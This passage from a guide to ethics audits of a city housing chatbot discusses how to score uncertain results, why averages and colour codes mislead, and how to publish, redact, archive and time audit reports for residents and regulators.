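An overall score depends heavily on how the auditor treats missing and uncertain results. Suppose the chatbot meets its criteria for transparency and accountability, fails on reliability and privacy, and has an inconclusive result on fairness, but the auditor does not have time to examine human oversight. The same evidence gives a score of 33 per cent if she counts passes out of all six criteria, 50 per cent if she counts only the four clear results, and 67 per cent if she treats the other two as passes.

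Reports with the same average score can also differ in what they cover. Four reports in the Audit Cards study have an average of 0.78. One of them, METR's evaluation of a Claude model, discusses limitations comprehensively but gives no information on access. Another, METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o1, gives some information on access but only a minimal account of limitations. Only the second would help a reader who wants to know what the auditors could see.

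Colour codes also don't show what data a result is based on. Gerchick and colleagues describe a New York audit whose dashboard marked every result green, for "clear", although the auditor had used only test data, not records of real applicants.

For a quick overview, the housing auditor could include a one-page table that gives each principle one of four verdicts: met, not met, inconclusive or not examined. She would put the severity of the worst problem and its finding number beside each verdict. Councillors could read the table in a minute and compare it line by line with next year's. If they insist on ranking many systems, it is safer to rank them by their most severe confirmed problem than by an average.

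### What to publish

Residents can act on a report only if they can read it. They might learn to ask a clerk about lodgers, or use the finding to support an appeal. Publication also helps other auditors. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* notes that organisations do not always have to disclose audit reports, so public knowledge about how to audit develops more slowly. The unpublished audit of a Latin American government's child-risk model is a more serious example, because families could not learn how often the model was wrong.

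Auditors have good reasons to withhold some details. Residents' conversations are private, and most of the test questions have to stay secret so that the auditor can use them again. If she finds that typing a stranger's claim number reveals the stranger's address, publishing the method before the city fixes the fault would endanger people. Even a table of results can expose private information about someone if a group in it is very small.

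Brundage and colleagues suggest several versions of a report. The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text. Other staff and government bodies would get a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a standard summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. The Digital Services Act similarly lets a platform remove confidential information from the public version, but the platform must send regulators the complete report with its reasons for the removals. In its guidance on redactions, the European Commission stresses that the Act aims for broad transparency and public scrutiny.

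A short public summary seems too little for an ethics audit of a public service. The city made its promises to residents, and they can't check a verdict without the criteria and the counts behind it. A better rule would be to publish the full report by default and let the city request specific deletions. The auditor would mark each deletion in the text with a reason, such as "security fault, to be published once repaired, or by 30 September at the latest". The city could not delete a criterion, a failed result, the number of people affected, or the fact that someone refused access. If the city and the auditor disagreed, someone they had both accepted before the audit began would decide.

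The auditor can usually protect individuals without hiding the result. If only four Somali speakers disputed a decision, she can leave out the details of their cases and still report that the office missed its own deadline for answering some of them. Leaving the group out altogether would be worse. In New York, auditors may exclude groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the published ratios.

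Reports must also remain available. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers saved a copy, so they had to drop it from their data. They recommend a public archive run by the enforcing agency, a new address for each report, and a machine-readable format. The city could publish its own reports this way, with the model version and test dates in each title.

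Prompt publication matters more for a chatbot than for most products. The first audit reports under the Digital Services Act were due by early September 2024, and the public saw them at the end of that year. During a similar delay, the housing chatbot's supplier might install a new model, so residents would be reading about a system that no longer exists. The auditor could publish urgent advice as soon as she confirms a serious fault, and the complete report later.

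The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that evaluators currently use such reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers have little time and often lack the technical background. Residents probably have even less time and technical knowledge, so the housing auditor should write a separate page for them, in the languages they use, and ask a few tenants to read it before publication. Its most important lines might be: "The chatbot often gives wrong answers about lodgers. Speak to a clerk before you decide not to claim."
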